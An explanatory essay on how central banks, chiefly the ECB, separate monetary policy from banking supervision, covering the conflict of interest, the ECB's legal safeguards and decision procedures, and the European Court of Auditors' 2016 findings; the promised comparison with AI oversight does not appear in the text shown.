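# Separating conflicting functions inside one agency: how central banks do it and whether AI oversight could copy it

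## Why a central bank with two jobs has a conflict of interest

A central bank issues a country's money and sets its short-term interest rate. Many central banks also supervise commercial banks, and some supervise insurers as well. The two jobs can conflict because the interest rate that keeps prices stable may cause a weak bank to fail. Some countries have given the jobs to two agencies. Others rely on functional separation, which keeps both jobs in one agency but sets rules on who decides, who works for whom and who sees what. The European Central Bank (ECB), the Bank of England, the US Federal Reserve and the Monetary Authority of Singapore all do both jobs today but separate them in very different ways. The Irish central bank tried its own form of functional separation from 2003 to 2010. A public body that both promotes and oversees an industry, such as AI, has a related problem.

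### The jobs and how they came together

Monetary policy means setting interest rates and the supply of central bank money, mainly to keep prices stable. When inflation is too high, the central bank raises its interest rate, which makes borrowing more expensive. Households and firms then spend less, so prices rise more slowly.

Prudential supervision means checking that individual banks and insurers are sound and making them act when they are not. Supervisors focus mainly on equity, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders and absorbs losses first. Macroprudential policy protects the financial system as a whole, for instance by requiring all banks to hold a capital buffer (extra equity).

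Emergency liquidity assistance is a central bank loan to a bank that is solvent, meaning its assets are worth more than its debts, but short of cash. This can happen because depositors may withdraw their money in a day, while borrowers repay over years. The textbook rule, which goes back to the Victorian writer Walter Bagehot, is to lend to illiquid banks but not insolvent ones. Goodhart and Schoenmaker (1993), in *Institutional Separation Between Supervisory and Monetary Agencies*, doubted that anyone can apply this rule. A bank that the market believes is solvent can nearly always borrow from other banks. A bank usually turns to the central bank because others suspect it is insolvent, and there is seldom time to go through its books. The emergency lender therefore badly needs the supervisor's information about the bank.

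Resolution, the orderly winding up or restructuring of a failing bank, can conflict with a central bank's other jobs. Supervisors who have passed a bank as sound have a reason to delay declaring it a failure, and a central bank that has lent to the bank has money at stake. Nika (2020) describes in *The ECB's Independence and the Principle of Separation* how the European Union made resolution a separate pillar of its banking union, alongside supervision.

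*EMU and banking supervision* (Padoa-Schioppa, 1999), a lecture by a member of the ECB's Executive Board, gives a historical explanation for why one institution would hold several of these jobs. Once paper replaced gold, somebody had to manage the quantity of money. Somebody also had to make sure that a deposit stayed as good as a banknote once deposits became most of the money people use. Governments generally gave both tasks to the same institution. Formal supervision came late. Britain had no regular system of it before the Banking Act of 1979; until then, by Goodhart and Schoenmaker's account, one senior Bank of England official kept an eye on the small firms at the centre of the money market.

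### How the conflict works

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by 92 of deposits and 8 of equity. It holds 30 of its assets in ten-year government bonds that pay 2% a year, which was the market rate when it bought them. Inflation then picks up, the central bank raises its rate, and the market rate on ten-year bonds rises to 5%. Nobody will now pay full price for a bond that pays 2%. For each 100 of bonds, the ten yearly payments of 2 are worth 15.4 today at a 5% rate, and the final repayment of 100 is worth 100/1.05¹⁰, or 61.4, so the price falls from 100 to 76.8. The bank loses 6.95 on its holding of 30, which is 87% of its equity.

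| Market rate | Value of the bonds | Equity | Equity as share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30.0 | 8.0 | 8.0% |
| 3% | 27.4 | 5.4 | 5.6% |
| 4% | 25.1 | 3.1 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 23.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |

Holding on to the bonds does not make the loss go away. Accounting rules may let the bank go on showing them at 30, but it will earn 2% on money for which depositors can sooner or later ask 5%. The shortfall is 0.9 a year, and ten years of it, discounted at 5%, again comes to 6.95. (A bank whose depositors are slow to ask for more interest gets off more lightly.)

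The officials who set interest rates look at inflation. If it is still too high, they will want to keep rates at 5% or raise them further, and a bank that lends less because it is short of equity is part of how the policy works. The supervisors look at the bank, which has 1.05 of equity and 92 of deposits. They can tell the shareholders to put in another 6.95. If the shareholders refuse, the bank could get back to 8% only by shrinking to about 13 of assets, which amounts to closing it. The supervisors can also hope for lower rates, since the bank would have three times as much equity left if rates had stopped rising at 4%. Officials responsible for both jobs can lower rates themselves, though inflation would then be higher.

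Economists call this financial dominance. *The architecture of supervision* (Ampudia, Beck and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a central bank departing from the best monetary policy to keep financial institutions stable. Goodhart and Schoenmaker collected suspected cases. The clearest involved US savings and loan associations, mortgage lenders that, much like the bank above, had funded long-term fixed-rate loans with short-term money. Goodhart and Schoenmaker thought these lenders' weakness had demonstrably affected US monetary policy. Many people also believed that Paul Volcker, then chair of the Federal Reserve, came under pressure in 1982 to give up tight money because it was hurting the largest American banks. It was rumoured in the City of London that fear for certain firms was one reason, probably a minor one, why Britain stopped defending its exchange rate in September 1992.

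This evidence is thin. The arguments happen in private, and Goodhart and Schoenmaker conceded that it is extremely hard to document how often they happen or what difference they make. They also judged that in Britain, politicians had done far more than worried supervisors to keep interest rates down.

A central bank may also adjust its supervision to suit monetary policy. In a slump it wants banks to lend, but capital rules constrain them most then, because profits are low and bad debts high. Rate-setters would therefore prefer supervisors to wait before asking the bank in the example for its 6.95. In a boom they may want supervisors to be stricter, since higher capital requirements restrain credit and partly substitute for a rate rise. *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans*, by Fraccaroli, cites a 2005 study by Ioannidou for the concern that a central bank supervises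 less strictly when it tightens monetary policy. A central bank that has lent to banks may also go easy on them because it loses money if they fail. Ampudia and colleagues call this supervisory forbearance.

The ECB's Governing Council, its highest decision-making body, played down this conflict of interest in a note of March 2001, which the Banque centrale du Luxembourg (2001) published in full. It argued that banks are generally fragile when the economy is weak, and that inflation is then low, so both jobs call for lower rates. This is right about banks that suffer in a recession, but it does not cover the bank in the example, which is in trouble because rates went up to fight inflation.

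Goodhart and Schoenmaker questioned whether a supervisor who warned that higher rates would make banks fail was necessarily pleading for the banks. Most macroeconomic models of the time left out bank failures, so the supervisor might have been offering a better forecast of the economy. They also expected the conflict to be worst where banks competed hard and funded long-term loans in wholesale markets, and mildest where a few powerful banks relied on household deposits. They noted that German banks were the least likely to cause the conflict, although concern about it was greatest in Germany.

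Low rates can also make the supervisor's job harder. Research reviewed by Ampudia and colleagues finds that long periods of low rates lead poorly capitalised banks to lend more to risky borrowers, against less collateral. A central bank that keeps rates low to spare weak banks today may have more of them to supervise later.

### One roof or two

The best arguments for keeping the jobs together are information and speed. A failing bank needs cash within hours, and the central bank is usually the only body that can supply it. Goodhart and Schoenmaker mention a Danish case in which the central bank gave a bank liquidity support, but the separate supervisory agency then closed it, apparently without consulting the central bank. Padoa-Schioppa said that the two functions keep at arm's length in normal times but must work closely together in a crisis. Supervisory data may also help in setting rates,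 since they have improved economic forecasts in US studies.

In theory, separate agencies can also work against each other. Suppose that a separate supervisor requires banks to hold more equity and they cut their lending. The central bank sees spending fall and lowers its interest rate. Banks respond by making riskier loans, and the supervisor tightens again. Each agency uses its own tool to undo the side effects of the other's, and in the models that Ampudia and colleagues survey, both end up further from their goals than if they had decided jointly.

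The argument for separate agencies is that a body with two goals may quietly sacrifice one if the other is easier to see or more embarrassing to miss. Separate agencies became more popular from the 1970s, with the fastest growth in the 1990s. The law article *United in Diversity?* (2018) attributes this growth to the view that each goal should have its own agency and instrument, leaving the central bank to focus on inflation.

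The second worry is that supervision could damage a central bank's reputation, which it needs if the public is to believe what it says about inflation. Supervisors get little credit for the failures they prevent and are blamed for those they miss. After the collapse of BCCI, an international bank supervised by the Bank of England, Goodhart and Schoenmaker noticed that officials there, who had long seen supervision as a natural part of their work, had begun to view losing it calmly or even with relief. The third worry is that a central bank could become too powerful. Central banks are unelected and, in most rich countries, independent, and a note published by the Banque centrale du Luxembourg acknowledges the objection that also giving them authority over the whole financial sector could upset democratic checks and balances.

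Splitting the jobs does not remove the conflict, as the same note points out, and governments that split them have usually had to set up committees of central bank, supervisor and finance ministry to deal with it. The central bank's reputation is at risk under either arrangement, because the public will blame the emergency lender for a bad rescue whoever supervised the bank. These arguments come from central bankers, who had an institutional interest in them. However, Goodhart and Schoenmaker (1995), in *Should the Functions of Monetary Policy and Banking Supervision Be Separated?*, saw a trend across 104 bank failures towards rescues with taxpayers' money. If taxpayers bear the loss, there is a stronger case for a supervisor that answers to the government. They still thought a complete division difficult, because the central bank would still supply the immediate cash.

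Opinion on whether central banks should supervise banks has shifted with events. Padoa-Schioppa, who had spent most of his career at a central bank that did so, admitted he was attached to that model but considered neither model right or wrong. By 1999, Italy and the Netherlands were the only 2 of the 12 countries on the Basel Committee, the international forum of bank supervisors, where the central bank was still the sole supervisor. The 2008 financial crisis then led several governments to move supervision back toward central banks. In *Should Monetary Policy be Separated From Banking Supervision?*, a note for the European Parliament, Whelan (2012) called the arguments for separation weak and recalled that most leading academics had rejected them in the 1990s.

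### What comparisons across countries can settle

Because theory supported both sides, economists turned to data. Goodhart and Schoenmaker's 1993 survey covered 90 bank failures in 22 countries, mostly from the 1980s and early 1990s. The authorities rescued 62 of the banks. Government money went into 3 of the 31 cases where the central bank was also the supervisor, and 17 of the other 59. This is weak evidence for combining the two jobs, because the sample was small and leaned towards large failures, and Goodhart and Schoenmaker attributed much of the result to close-knit groups of banks that a central bank could still persuade to pay for a rescue. They were equally wary of an earlier finding that countries with supervising central banks had higher inflation. In many of those countries, a finance ministry told the central bank where to set interest rates, which could explain the inflation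 on its own.

Later studies used many more countries. Eichengreen and Dincer (2011), in *Who Should Supervise?*, followed as many as 140 from 1998 to 2010. They found that bad loans were lower relative to the size of the economy where an independent agency supervised banks than where the central bank did. They also found weaker evidence that countries with independent agencies had fewer banking crises. Fraccaroli, using data on 116 countries from 1970 to 2016, also found more bad loans where central banks supervised, but the link disappeared after adjusting for conditions common to all countries in a given year. Bad loans were still lower where a central bank and an agency shared supervision, and this held in countries with a high risk of capture, meaning that supervisors come to serve the banks they watch. Ampudia and colleagues, in a paper that the ECB published, found no sign that prices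 or banks are less stable where the central bank has both functions.

These results conflict, and data from more countries would probably not reconcile them, because governments do not choose a supervisor at random. Eichengreen and Dincer show that poorer countries tend to use the central bank, perhaps because few other public bodies there can do the work, and that countries with a history of inflation more often set up an independent agency. Poor countries may well have more bad loans whoever supervises their banks. Eichengreen and Dincer tried to correct for this by predicting each country's choice from traits that change slowly, such as the rule of law and the origin of its legal code. That works only if those traits affect bad loans solely through the choice of supervisor. This is hard to believe of the rule of law, which affects whether a bank can collect a debt in court.

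The outcomes are also ambiguous. A low number of bank failures may reflect good supervision or a habit of keeping bad banks alive. Many studies also classify the supervisor as either the central bank or a separate agency, although both supervise in countries like the United States, Germany and Japan. Fraccaroli adds a third category for these countries. But a central bank with strict internal separation between its two jobs still counts the same as one with none, so these studies provide almost no evidence on whether such separation works, and that question requires looking at individual institutions.

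### Between merger and separation

In a full merger, the same people set interest rates and supervise banks, using one staff and a common set of files. Separate agencies each have their own law, board and budget, and share information only by agreement. Functional separation lies between the two. *United in Diversity?* points out that two parts of one institution can be separated from each other, and may then cooperate or ignore each other. EU law requires this kind of separation inside the ECB.

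Separating the two jobs inside the central bank lets it keep its supervisory knowledge and its ability to act quickly in a crisis, while giving the officials who set interest rates no say over a particular bank. But the separation that blocks improper influence can also block useful information. In the example, rate-setters might reasonably want to know that many banks hold bonds like these, but they should not ask supervisors to overlook one bank's losses. How well an arrangement prevents such requests while letting useful information through depends on its details, which fall under six elements of separation.

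1. The legal objective is what the law tells each function to aim for, and which aim comes first if they collide.
2. The deciding body is the board or committee with the final say on each function, and what matters most is how far the two memberships overlap.
3. Staff and reporting lines settle whether the same people work on both functions, and which senior official controls their pay and promotion.
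4. Information covers what each side may see of the other's files, who approves an exchange, and what changes in an emergency.
5. Money means where each function gets its budget, and whether one side can starve the other or depends on the firms it supervises.
6. The outside check is whoever can find out from outside the agency that the separation has failed, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor, and do something about it.

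## How the ECB separates banking supervision from monetary policy

The ECB is the central bank of the countries that use the euro. Since November 2014 it has also supervised their banks, and EU law requires it to keep this work separate from monetary policy, a rule called the separation principle. The rule is hard to follow because the EU treaty gives the Governing Council, which sets interest rates, the final say on all ECB decisions. Most of the ECB's arrangements for separating the two functions are meant to work around this.

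### Why the ECB became a supervisor

Before 2014, each euro country supervised its own banks. In 2012, Spain and Cyprus took on so much debt rescuing failing banks that they needed help from the European Stability Mechanism, the euro countries' common rescue fund. According to *United in Diversity?*, the other euro countries were now paying for national supervisors' mistakes, which was a reason to move supervision to the euro-area level.

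On 29 June 2012, the leaders of the euro countries agreed that the euro area's rescue fund could put money directly into banks once there was an effective single supervisor involving the ECB. The European Commission proposed a law that September, and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, adopted it as Regulation 1024/2013 in October 2013. The ECB took over banking supervision on 4 November 2014. The Council chose the ECB because it already had expertise in the economy and financial stability, and because many national central banks already supervised banks, according to the regulation as reprinted in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision, Volume I* (2026).

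Choosing the ECB was also convenient because governments did not have to amend the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 127(6) already allowed the Council to give the ECB "specific tasks" in supervising banks and other financial firms, except insurers.

This clause is what remained of a more ambitious plan. Nika describes a 1990 draft statute that would have had the ECB and the national central banks jointly help carry out supervision. The final statute left supervision out of their basic tasks after strong opposition led by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, which warned of a conflict of interest with monetary policy.

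Germany raised the same objection when the ECB was about to become a supervisor, and this time it won strict separation inside the ECB. A regulation under Article 127(6) needs the consent of every government, so Germany had a veto. In Germany's own system, the Bundesbank collects information about individual banks, and a separate agency, BaFin, takes the supervisory decisions.

The treaty limited how far the ECB could separate supervision from monetary policy, because only the Governing Council can take supervisory decisions on the ECB's behalf. The Governing Council consists of the six members of the Executive Board, who run the ECB from day to day, and the governors of the euro countries' central banks. Because a regulation ranks below the treaty, the Council of the EU could not use one to transfer the Governing Council's authority to a new body. It instead created a Supervisory Board,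 which does the supervisory work and prepares complete decisions for the Governing Council to adopt.

### What Articles 25 and 26 require

Article 25 of the regulation sets out the separation principle. As a supervisor, the ECB may pursue only the objectives of the regulation, chiefly the safety of banks and the stability of the financial system. Supervision may neither interfere with monetary policy nor be determined by it. On a plain reading, the ECB may not hold interest rates down to save the bank in the earlier example, or go easy on that bank to encourage lending.

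The ECB also lends to banks as part of monetary policy, and it has always checked whether these borrowers are solvent. Article 25 leaves those checks in place. Two parts of the ECB may therefore examine the same bank and reach different conclusions.

The ECB's supervisory staff must work in different units from its monetary policy staff and have their own reporting lines. The Governing Council must also hold separate meetings, with separate agendas, for supervision and monetary policy. This is a modest safeguard because the same people attend both, but it makes it harder to bargain over a bank and an interest rate in the same meeting. Under the rules of procedure in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision, Volume III* (2026), the Executive Board draws up the agenda of the supervisory meetings on a proposal from the Supervisory Board, whose secretary keeps the record.

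Under Article 26, the Supervisory Board has a Chair, a Vice-Chair, four ECB representatives and one member from the supervisor of each participating country. Each member has one vote on ordinary decisions, and the Chair breaks ties. The Chair works full-time for a single five-year term and cannot be a member of the Governing Council. The ECB proposes a candidate for Chair, the European Parliament must approve them, and the Council of the EU appoints them. The Governing Council chooses the four ECB representatives, who may not perform duties directly related to monetary policy.

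These restrictions apply to only a few members. The ECB's annual report on supervision for 2025 lists 21 participating countries, so a full board has 27 votes. The Chair and the four ECB representatives hold five of them. The Vice-Chair must sit on the Executive Board and so also votes on interest rates. In 15 of the 21 countries, the national member came from the central bank, and nearly all of those banks' governors sat on the Governing Council.

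The ECB charges banks an annual fee for supervision, which may not exceed the cost, and must show its supervisory spending separately in its budget. These rules make it difficult to use one function's money to pay for the other. However, the Governing Council, which sets monetary policy, also decides how much the supervisors can spend, because it adopts the whole budget on a proposal from the Executive Board. The Chair and Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board have only a right to be consulted.

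Several outside bodies can check on the separation. The ECB must report to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU on how it has complied with the separation requirement, and the Chair must attend parliamentary hearings on request. The European Court of Auditors can examine how efficiently the ECB manages supervision. The European Commission must review the regulation every three years and assess whether the separation of functions and budgets is effective. The review must take any treaty changes into account, so the governments that adopted the regulation evidently thought the treaty might change.

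### One decision from start to finish

Suppose the bank in the earlier example, which has lost most of its equity on government bonds, is one of the large banks the ECB supervises directly. There were 113 such banking groups in January 2025. A joint supervisory team of staff from the ECB and national supervisors monitors each one. This bank's team finds that it is short of equity and drafts a decision that would stop it from paying dividends and make it reduce its risks.

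The bank has a right to be heard before the ECB decides. It may see the ECB's file, except for confidential material, and the ECB may rely only on objections that the bank has had a chance to answer. If waiting could cause significant damage to the financial system, the ECB may take a provisional decision first and hear the bank as soon as possible afterwards.

The Supervisory Board decides on the draft by simple majority. It met 16 times in 2025, but took most of its decisions in writing. In a written procedure, members normally have at least five working days to reply, and not replying counts as approval. Any three voting members can have the matter put on the next meeting's agenda instead.

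The draft then enters the non-objection procedure. The Supervisory Board sends it to the Governing Council with a note of the main reasons, and at the same time to the national supervisor concerned. If the Governing Council does not object within ten working days, the draft becomes a decision of the ECB. In an emergency, the Supervisory Board sets a period of no more than 48 hours. Both bodies treat silence as consent, so a decision can in principle take effect without anyone having voted for it.

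The Governing Council can reject the draft but cannot rewrite it. If it objects, it must give its reasons in writing, "in particular stating monetary policy concerns". This is hard to reconcile with Article 25, under which monetary policy may not determine supervision, because monetary policy is the only ground for blocking a supervisory decision that Article 26 mentions. In the example, the Governing Council might argue that many such orders at once would reduce lending by more than the fight against inflation requires. The two articles are compatible if the Governing Council may protect monetary policy from supervisory decisions but may not use supervision as a tool of monetary policy, though that distinction would be hard to apply in a real case.

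A national supervisor that disagrees with the objection can ask for mediation, and the Supervisory Board must pass on the request if it arrives within five working days. Neither the bank nor the Supervisory Board can start mediation alone. Each country picks one member of the Mediation Panel from the Governing Council or the Supervisory Board. The Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board, who belongs to both bodies, chairs the panel but is not a member of it. A committee of the Vice-Chair and four panel members drafts an opinion. Panel members from countries whose supervisors asked for mediation cannot serve on the committee.

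| Step | Longest time allowed, in working days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The Governing Council objects to the draft | 10 | 10 |
| The Supervisory Board files a request for mediation | 10 | 20 |
| The Mediation Panel gives its opinion | 20 | 40 |
| The Supervisory Board submits a new draft | 10 | 50 |
| The Governing Council accepts the new draft or objects again | 10 | 60 |

The full sequence can take about twelve weeks, although the chairs can shorten some of the steps in urgent cases. Under Article 25, the panel is supposed to "resolve" differences of view, but under the ECB's own rules its opinion binds neither the Supervisory Board nor the Governing Council. Nobody can ask for mediation a second time over the new draft. The Governing Council therefore gets its way if it objects twice. The ECB had little choice about making the opinion non-binding, since a panel with binding powers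 would have taken the final decision away from the Governing Council, contrary to the treaty.

If the decision is adopted, the bank has one month to take it to the Administrative Board of Review. The Governing Council appoints its five experts, who may not currently work for the ECB or for a national authority involved in the supervision. They have two months to give a non-binding opinion on whether the decision complies with the regulation. The Supervisory Board then proposes to keep, amend or withdraw the decision, and the Governing Council again has ten working days to object. Meanwhile the bank must comply, unless the Governing Council suspends the decision. The bank can also challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice.

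Between 2014 and 2025 the Administrative Board of Review completed 44 opinions. It proposed keeping the decision in 24 cases, changing it or improving its reasoning in 10, and scrapping it in 2. It found the other 8 requests inadmissible. Because Article 25 is part of the regulation, a bank could in principle complain that monetary policy had determined a decision against it, but the bank would struggle to prove this. The ECB may treat its internal documents as confidential and keep them out of the file the bank sees.

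### Decisions that skip both boards

More than half of the ECB's decisions about individual banks no longer take this route. *Decision (EU) 2017/933 of the European Central Bank* (2017) sets the general framework under which certain managers known as heads of work units can take supervisory decisions themselves. The Governing Council first delegated decisions on whether a bank is significant enough for direct supervision and whether its directors are fit for their posts. It added some decisions about banks' capital in 2018, internal risk models in 2021 and inspections in 2023.

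In 2025 the ECB took 2,549 decisions about particular banks. Its managers took 1,395 of them, or 55%. The Governing Council adopted the other 1,154 under the non-objection procedure.

The ECB has since delegated more decisions. *Decision (EU) 2026/564 of the European Central Bank* (2026) allows managers to approve mergers that have a limited effect on a bank's capital, liquidity and governance, but not to refuse mergers or decide complex or sensitive cases. Donnery and Amis (2026), in *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience*, reported that the ECB was extending delegation to more types of decision. They also described a fast track for standard capital transactions, which cut approval times from several months to about a week. Around 80% of banks' applications to reduce their capital qualified for the fast track in the first four months of 2026.

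Unlike the non-objection procedure, delegation keeps the people who set interest rates entirely out of routine supervision. But monetary policy was least likely to influence those routine decisions. The Governing Council still has the final say on decisions that are not routine, such as an order to a large, weak bank.

### Who works for whom and who sees what

Article 25 left the internal rules to the ECB, which adopted them in September 2014 as Decision ECB/2014/39. The text has not changed since. The ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision, Volume II* (August 2026) prints the original wording, and EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, lists the decision as in force. Article 1 of the decision repeats the separation principle, and Article 2 defines the terms.

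Article 3 covers organisation and staff. The ECB set up four departments for supervision and a secretariat for the Supervisory Board. Their staff report to the Chair and Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board on the substance of their work, but to the Executive Board on organisation, personnel and administration. The Executive Board must consult the Chair and Vice-Chair about how it organises supervision but does not need their agreement. The Executive Board, whose members help set interest rates, therefore has final authority over the supervisors' departments and careers.

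The same article permits shared services, such as legal or IT departments that work for both functions. They save the ECB from paying for the same services twice, and several contain divisions that work only on supervision. Shared services are exempt from the decision's main restrictions on passing information between the two sides, so a lawyer in a shared department may know what both sides are doing. The ECB says it uses shared services only where this will not create a conflict of interest. Article 4 also binds supervisory staff to professional secrecy, even after they leave. They may generally disclose confidential information only in a form that does not identify individual banks.

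Articles 5 and 6 cover exchanges of information between the ECB's supervisory and monetary sides. The side requesting confidential information must show a need to know, meaning that it needs the information for one of the ECB's legal tasks. The side that owns the information normally decides whether to share it, and the Executive Board settles disputes. The Executive Board must approve the sharing of the most sensitive material.

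| Information requested | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Banks' regular supervisory returns with their names, and other raw data | The Executive Board must approve |
| The same returns without names, for the monetary side | Supervisors must hand them over if the monetary side shows a need |
| Combined figures that reveal nothing about individual banks or pending decisions | The side that owns them may agree |
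| Assessments and policy recommendations | The Executive Board must expressly authorise it |
| Anything relevant to an emergency | Nobody; the side that has it must pass it on without delay |

In the earlier example, monetary policy staff might want to know how many banks would lose most of their equity if rates rose again. They could ask for the banks' returns without names, and the supervisors would have to supply them. To get the supervisors' opinion on whether a particular bank would survive, they would need the Executive Board's permission. The same restrictions apply to supervisors, who need permission to see the monetary side's assessments. Whoever receives confidential information must analyse it independently and for their own function's purposes. Under Article 7, EU data protection law applies to personal data.

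Executive Board approval may restrict data sharing less than it appears to. The ECB reports that in 2025 its departments exchanged sensitive data under a framework that the Board had approved and reviews from time to time, which suggests that staff do not need a new decision for every request. The Board is also an odd choice to decide whether monetary policy staff may have data on named banks, because its members are those staff's own superiors. All six members vote on interest rates, and only one also sits on the Supervisory Board, as its Vice-Chair.

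Article 8 lifts the restrictions of Article 6 in an emergency and requires both sides to share any information relevant to it. The ECB activated this exception temporarily in 2025 because of geopolitical tensions. The exception reflects Padoa-Schioppa's view that the two functions must work closely together in a crisis. But a central bank also has the most reason to spare a weak bank during a crisis, so the exception lifts the limits on sharing information when the conflict of interest is likely to be strongest.

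### Whether the Governing Council still decides both

Nika concludes that the ECB has not fully achieved separation. Sooner or later it will face a monetary policy choice that affects the soundness of important euro-area banks, and having a second board does not remove that conflict. Nika therefore proposes carefully revising the ECB's powers, which may require a treaty amendment. The amendment could, for instance, allow the Supervisory Board to take final decisions itself.

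Lawyers also disagree about whether the treaty permitted the arrangement, because Article 127(6) allows the Council to give the ECB only "specific tasks" and they interpret differently how much supervision that phrase covers. Nika questions whether provisions written for a purely monetary institution can support so large an extension of its role.

Defenders of the design can reply that, under the non-objection procedure, a draft decision doesn't need the Governing Council's approval and takes effect unless a majority of the Council objects within ten working days and explains why in writing. The Council also cannot weaken a draft or, in ordinary supervision, write its own. A governor who wanted to protect a bank at home would have to persuade colleagues from other countries to block the whole decision, and the Supervisory Board and the national supervisors concerned would see their reasons.

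This is a good answer to the charge that the Governing Council decides everything twice, but it is less convincing about pressure before the vote. Most national members of the Supervisory Board work for central banks whose governors sit on the Governing Council. If these members expect an objection, they may soften the draft in advance, leaving the Governing Council nothing to object to. A lack of objections could therefore mean either that the Governing Council stays out of supervision or that the draft was already changed to suit it.

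The reply also fails for macroprudential policy. National authorities take the lead on measures such as capital buffers for all banks, but the ECB can object to their plans or impose stricter requirements. In these cases the Governing Council may amend the Supervisory Board's proposals. It may also request a proposal and decide without one if none arrives. The people who set interest rates therefore have the most control over the supervisory tool that comes closest to substituting for them. Nika considers the macroprudential role the more controversial part of the ECB's new powers and finds the role's limits unclear.

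*United in Diversity?* makes almost the opposite criticism, arguing that the law does not require the two functions to ignore each other and that it might be harmful if they did. Interest rates affect the economy through banks, so a central bank that wants stable prices has a legitimate interest in whether banks are working properly. By the same reasoning, supervisors may consider how their decisions affect the transmission of monetary policy. In practice, the ECB's longer-term refinancing operations, a monetary policy tool that included loans to banks for up to four years, also gave some relief to banks with low profits.

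This reading is hard to reconcile with how the EU's own legislators have described the principle. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2015/159* (2015), a law on the ECB's power to impose fines, says the ECB is to follow the separation principle "without restriction" in all its tasks. *United in Diversity?* criticises such absolute language because it leads the public to expect more separation than the law can guarantee when economic conditions change, as happened with earlier rules for the euro. The article suggests treating the law as a guide to how officials should reach and justify their decisions, and calls for stronger democratic legitimacy for the ECB. On that view, requiring written reasons for an objection may do more good than banning one function from influencing the other, because outsiders can check whether officials gave reasons but not what they had in mind.

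## How the ECB's separation has held up since 2014

There is no public proof that, since becoming a supervisor in November 2014, the ECB has set interest rates to protect banks or supervised banks leniently to help monetary policy. This is only mildly reassuring, because few outsiders have been able to check. The main evidence comes from an audit in 2016 and from four crises that gave the ECB reason to let one function influence the other. Since 2025, the ECB's leaders have proposed giving the Governing Council a regular say on how much capital euro-area banks hold in total.

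### What the auditors were allowed to see

The European Court of Auditors' *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (Special Report 29/2016) is the most detailed outside examination of the separation. The Court checks how EU institutions spend money and manage themselves. Its auditors interviewed senior ECB supervisors, read internal documents and sent questionnaires to national supervisors and large banks. They also compared the rules on outside audit with those in Australia, Canada and the United States.

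The ECB refused to give the auditors the minutes and decisions of the Supervisory Board. For a sample of 16 decisions, they received tables of dates but none of the underlying documents. On desk-based supervision, they saw about 42 of the 346 pages of the supervisors' manual. Three banks told the auditors that they had not received a hearing before the ECB made its decision, but the auditors could not check this.

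The dispute was about a phrase in the ECB's statute, which lets the Court examine the "operational efficiency of the management of the ECB". Negotiators settled on those words in 1991, when they were planning a purely monetary institution and did not want auditors to judge monetary policy. The ECB argued that the phrase did not cover minutes or individual decisions, and that it had supplied everything the phrase did cover.

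The European Court of Auditors concluded that the ECB applied the separation principle but that its organisation put the appearance of independence at risk. The auditors based the first finding mostly on the written rules. They relied solely on the ECB's statement that the Governing Council kept separate meetings and agendas for its two roles. Apart from the ECB's published decision on separation, they received no document showing how the ECB put the principle into practice or whether anyone monitored it.

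### Shared services, money and staff

The auditors could say more about the organisation chart. They listed six shared services and the conflicts that might arise in each.

| Shared service | Separate division for supervision? | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | No | The two functions compete for resources and attention |
| Information technology | No | The two functions compete for resources and need different systems |
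| Communication | No | One press team irons out a disagreement, and neither side likes the result |
| Personnel, budget and organisation | No | The Executive Board alone controls hiring, promotion and dismissal, although supervisors answer to the Chair of the Supervisory Board |
| Internal audit | Very limited | The main risks in supervision wait while auditors look at other things |
| Legal services | Yes, up to the deputy head | One side's legal view dominates, since both sides share a head of department |

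None of the six services had specific safeguards beyond the ECB's general rules on separation and ethics, and the ECB had not analysed each service's risks. Those risks differ a good deal. A dispute over computers wastes money, but lawyers advise on whether a supervisory measure is lawful. A head of legal services who hears both sides could settle a disagreement before either board knows it exists.

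The ECB replied that full separation applies only to staff who make policy, whereas shared services provide technical help. It said the regulation does not require "Chinese walls", or internal information barriers, and is designed to let the two sides exchange information. It agreed to examine the risks but refused to create separate reporting lines for supervisory work in the shared services, which it said would be costly and inefficient. The ECB's reading of the regulation is fair, though "technical help" is a loose description of legal advice.

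The European Court of Auditors also found that the Supervisory Board plans the ECB's supervision but doesn't control the staff or budget for it. A committee of experts from the ECB and the national central banks advises the Governing Council on the budgets of both functions. Neither this committee nor the finance department reports to the Supervisory Board. The auditors wanted the Board's Chair and Vice-Chair to have a larger role in the budget. The ECB refused because the treaty gives these powers to the Executive Board and the Governing Council, and added that the Vice-Chair sits on both of those bodies and can represent supervision there. But the Vice-Chair also votes on interest rates, so those seats are a weak guarantee that the two functions are separate.

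One problem was the staffing of internal audit. In March 2013 the ECB's internal auditors calculated that they needed at least 16 full-time posts to check the new supervisory function. The Governing Council approved seven, which also had to cover statistics, and gave no reason for the cut. One of the seven went to investigations and another to IT projects, which left five.

The staff shortage was in the unit that was supposed to check on the supervisors, which would also have been the best placed to notice a breach of the separation. It does not show that the monetary side deprived the supervisors of staff. The ECB approved 1,073 supervisory posts for 2015 and had filled about 96% of them by the end of that year.

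### Too many decisions to read

The Supervisory Board took 1,450 decisions in its first year, between five and six every working day. Of these, 661 were about whether a bank's directors were fit for their posts, and only 119 came from the annual review in which supervisors set each bank's capital requirement.

All of the supervisory decisions went on to the Governing Council. Danièle Nouy, who then chaired the Supervisory Board, said publicly that the Governing Council could not look into every detail and had to trust the Board. Nouy herself never saw some of the decisions. The volume probably protected supervision from interference, since governors could not influence decisions they did not read. But the body legally responsible for the decisions was approving most of them without examining them, which is one reason the ECB began delegating routine decisions to managers in 2017.

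Nobody had used the Mediation Panel by the time of the audit, but this is limited evidence of how well the separation worked. The Governing Council may never have objected to a draft, or it may have objected without any national supervisor complaining. Supervisors may also have softened drafts it might object to before submitting them. The minutes might have shown which.

### Better access for the auditors

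In late 2017 the heads of the German and Dutch national audit offices took up the complaint. *Risky gap in the control of European banking supervision*, published by the Dutch office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, described the ECB's supervision as becoming a "black box". Both offices had previously examined how their national supervisors assessed banks, and those examinations went well beyond what the European auditors could now do. Auditors in some other countries, including Belgium, Greece and Italy, had lacked this power even under national supervision.

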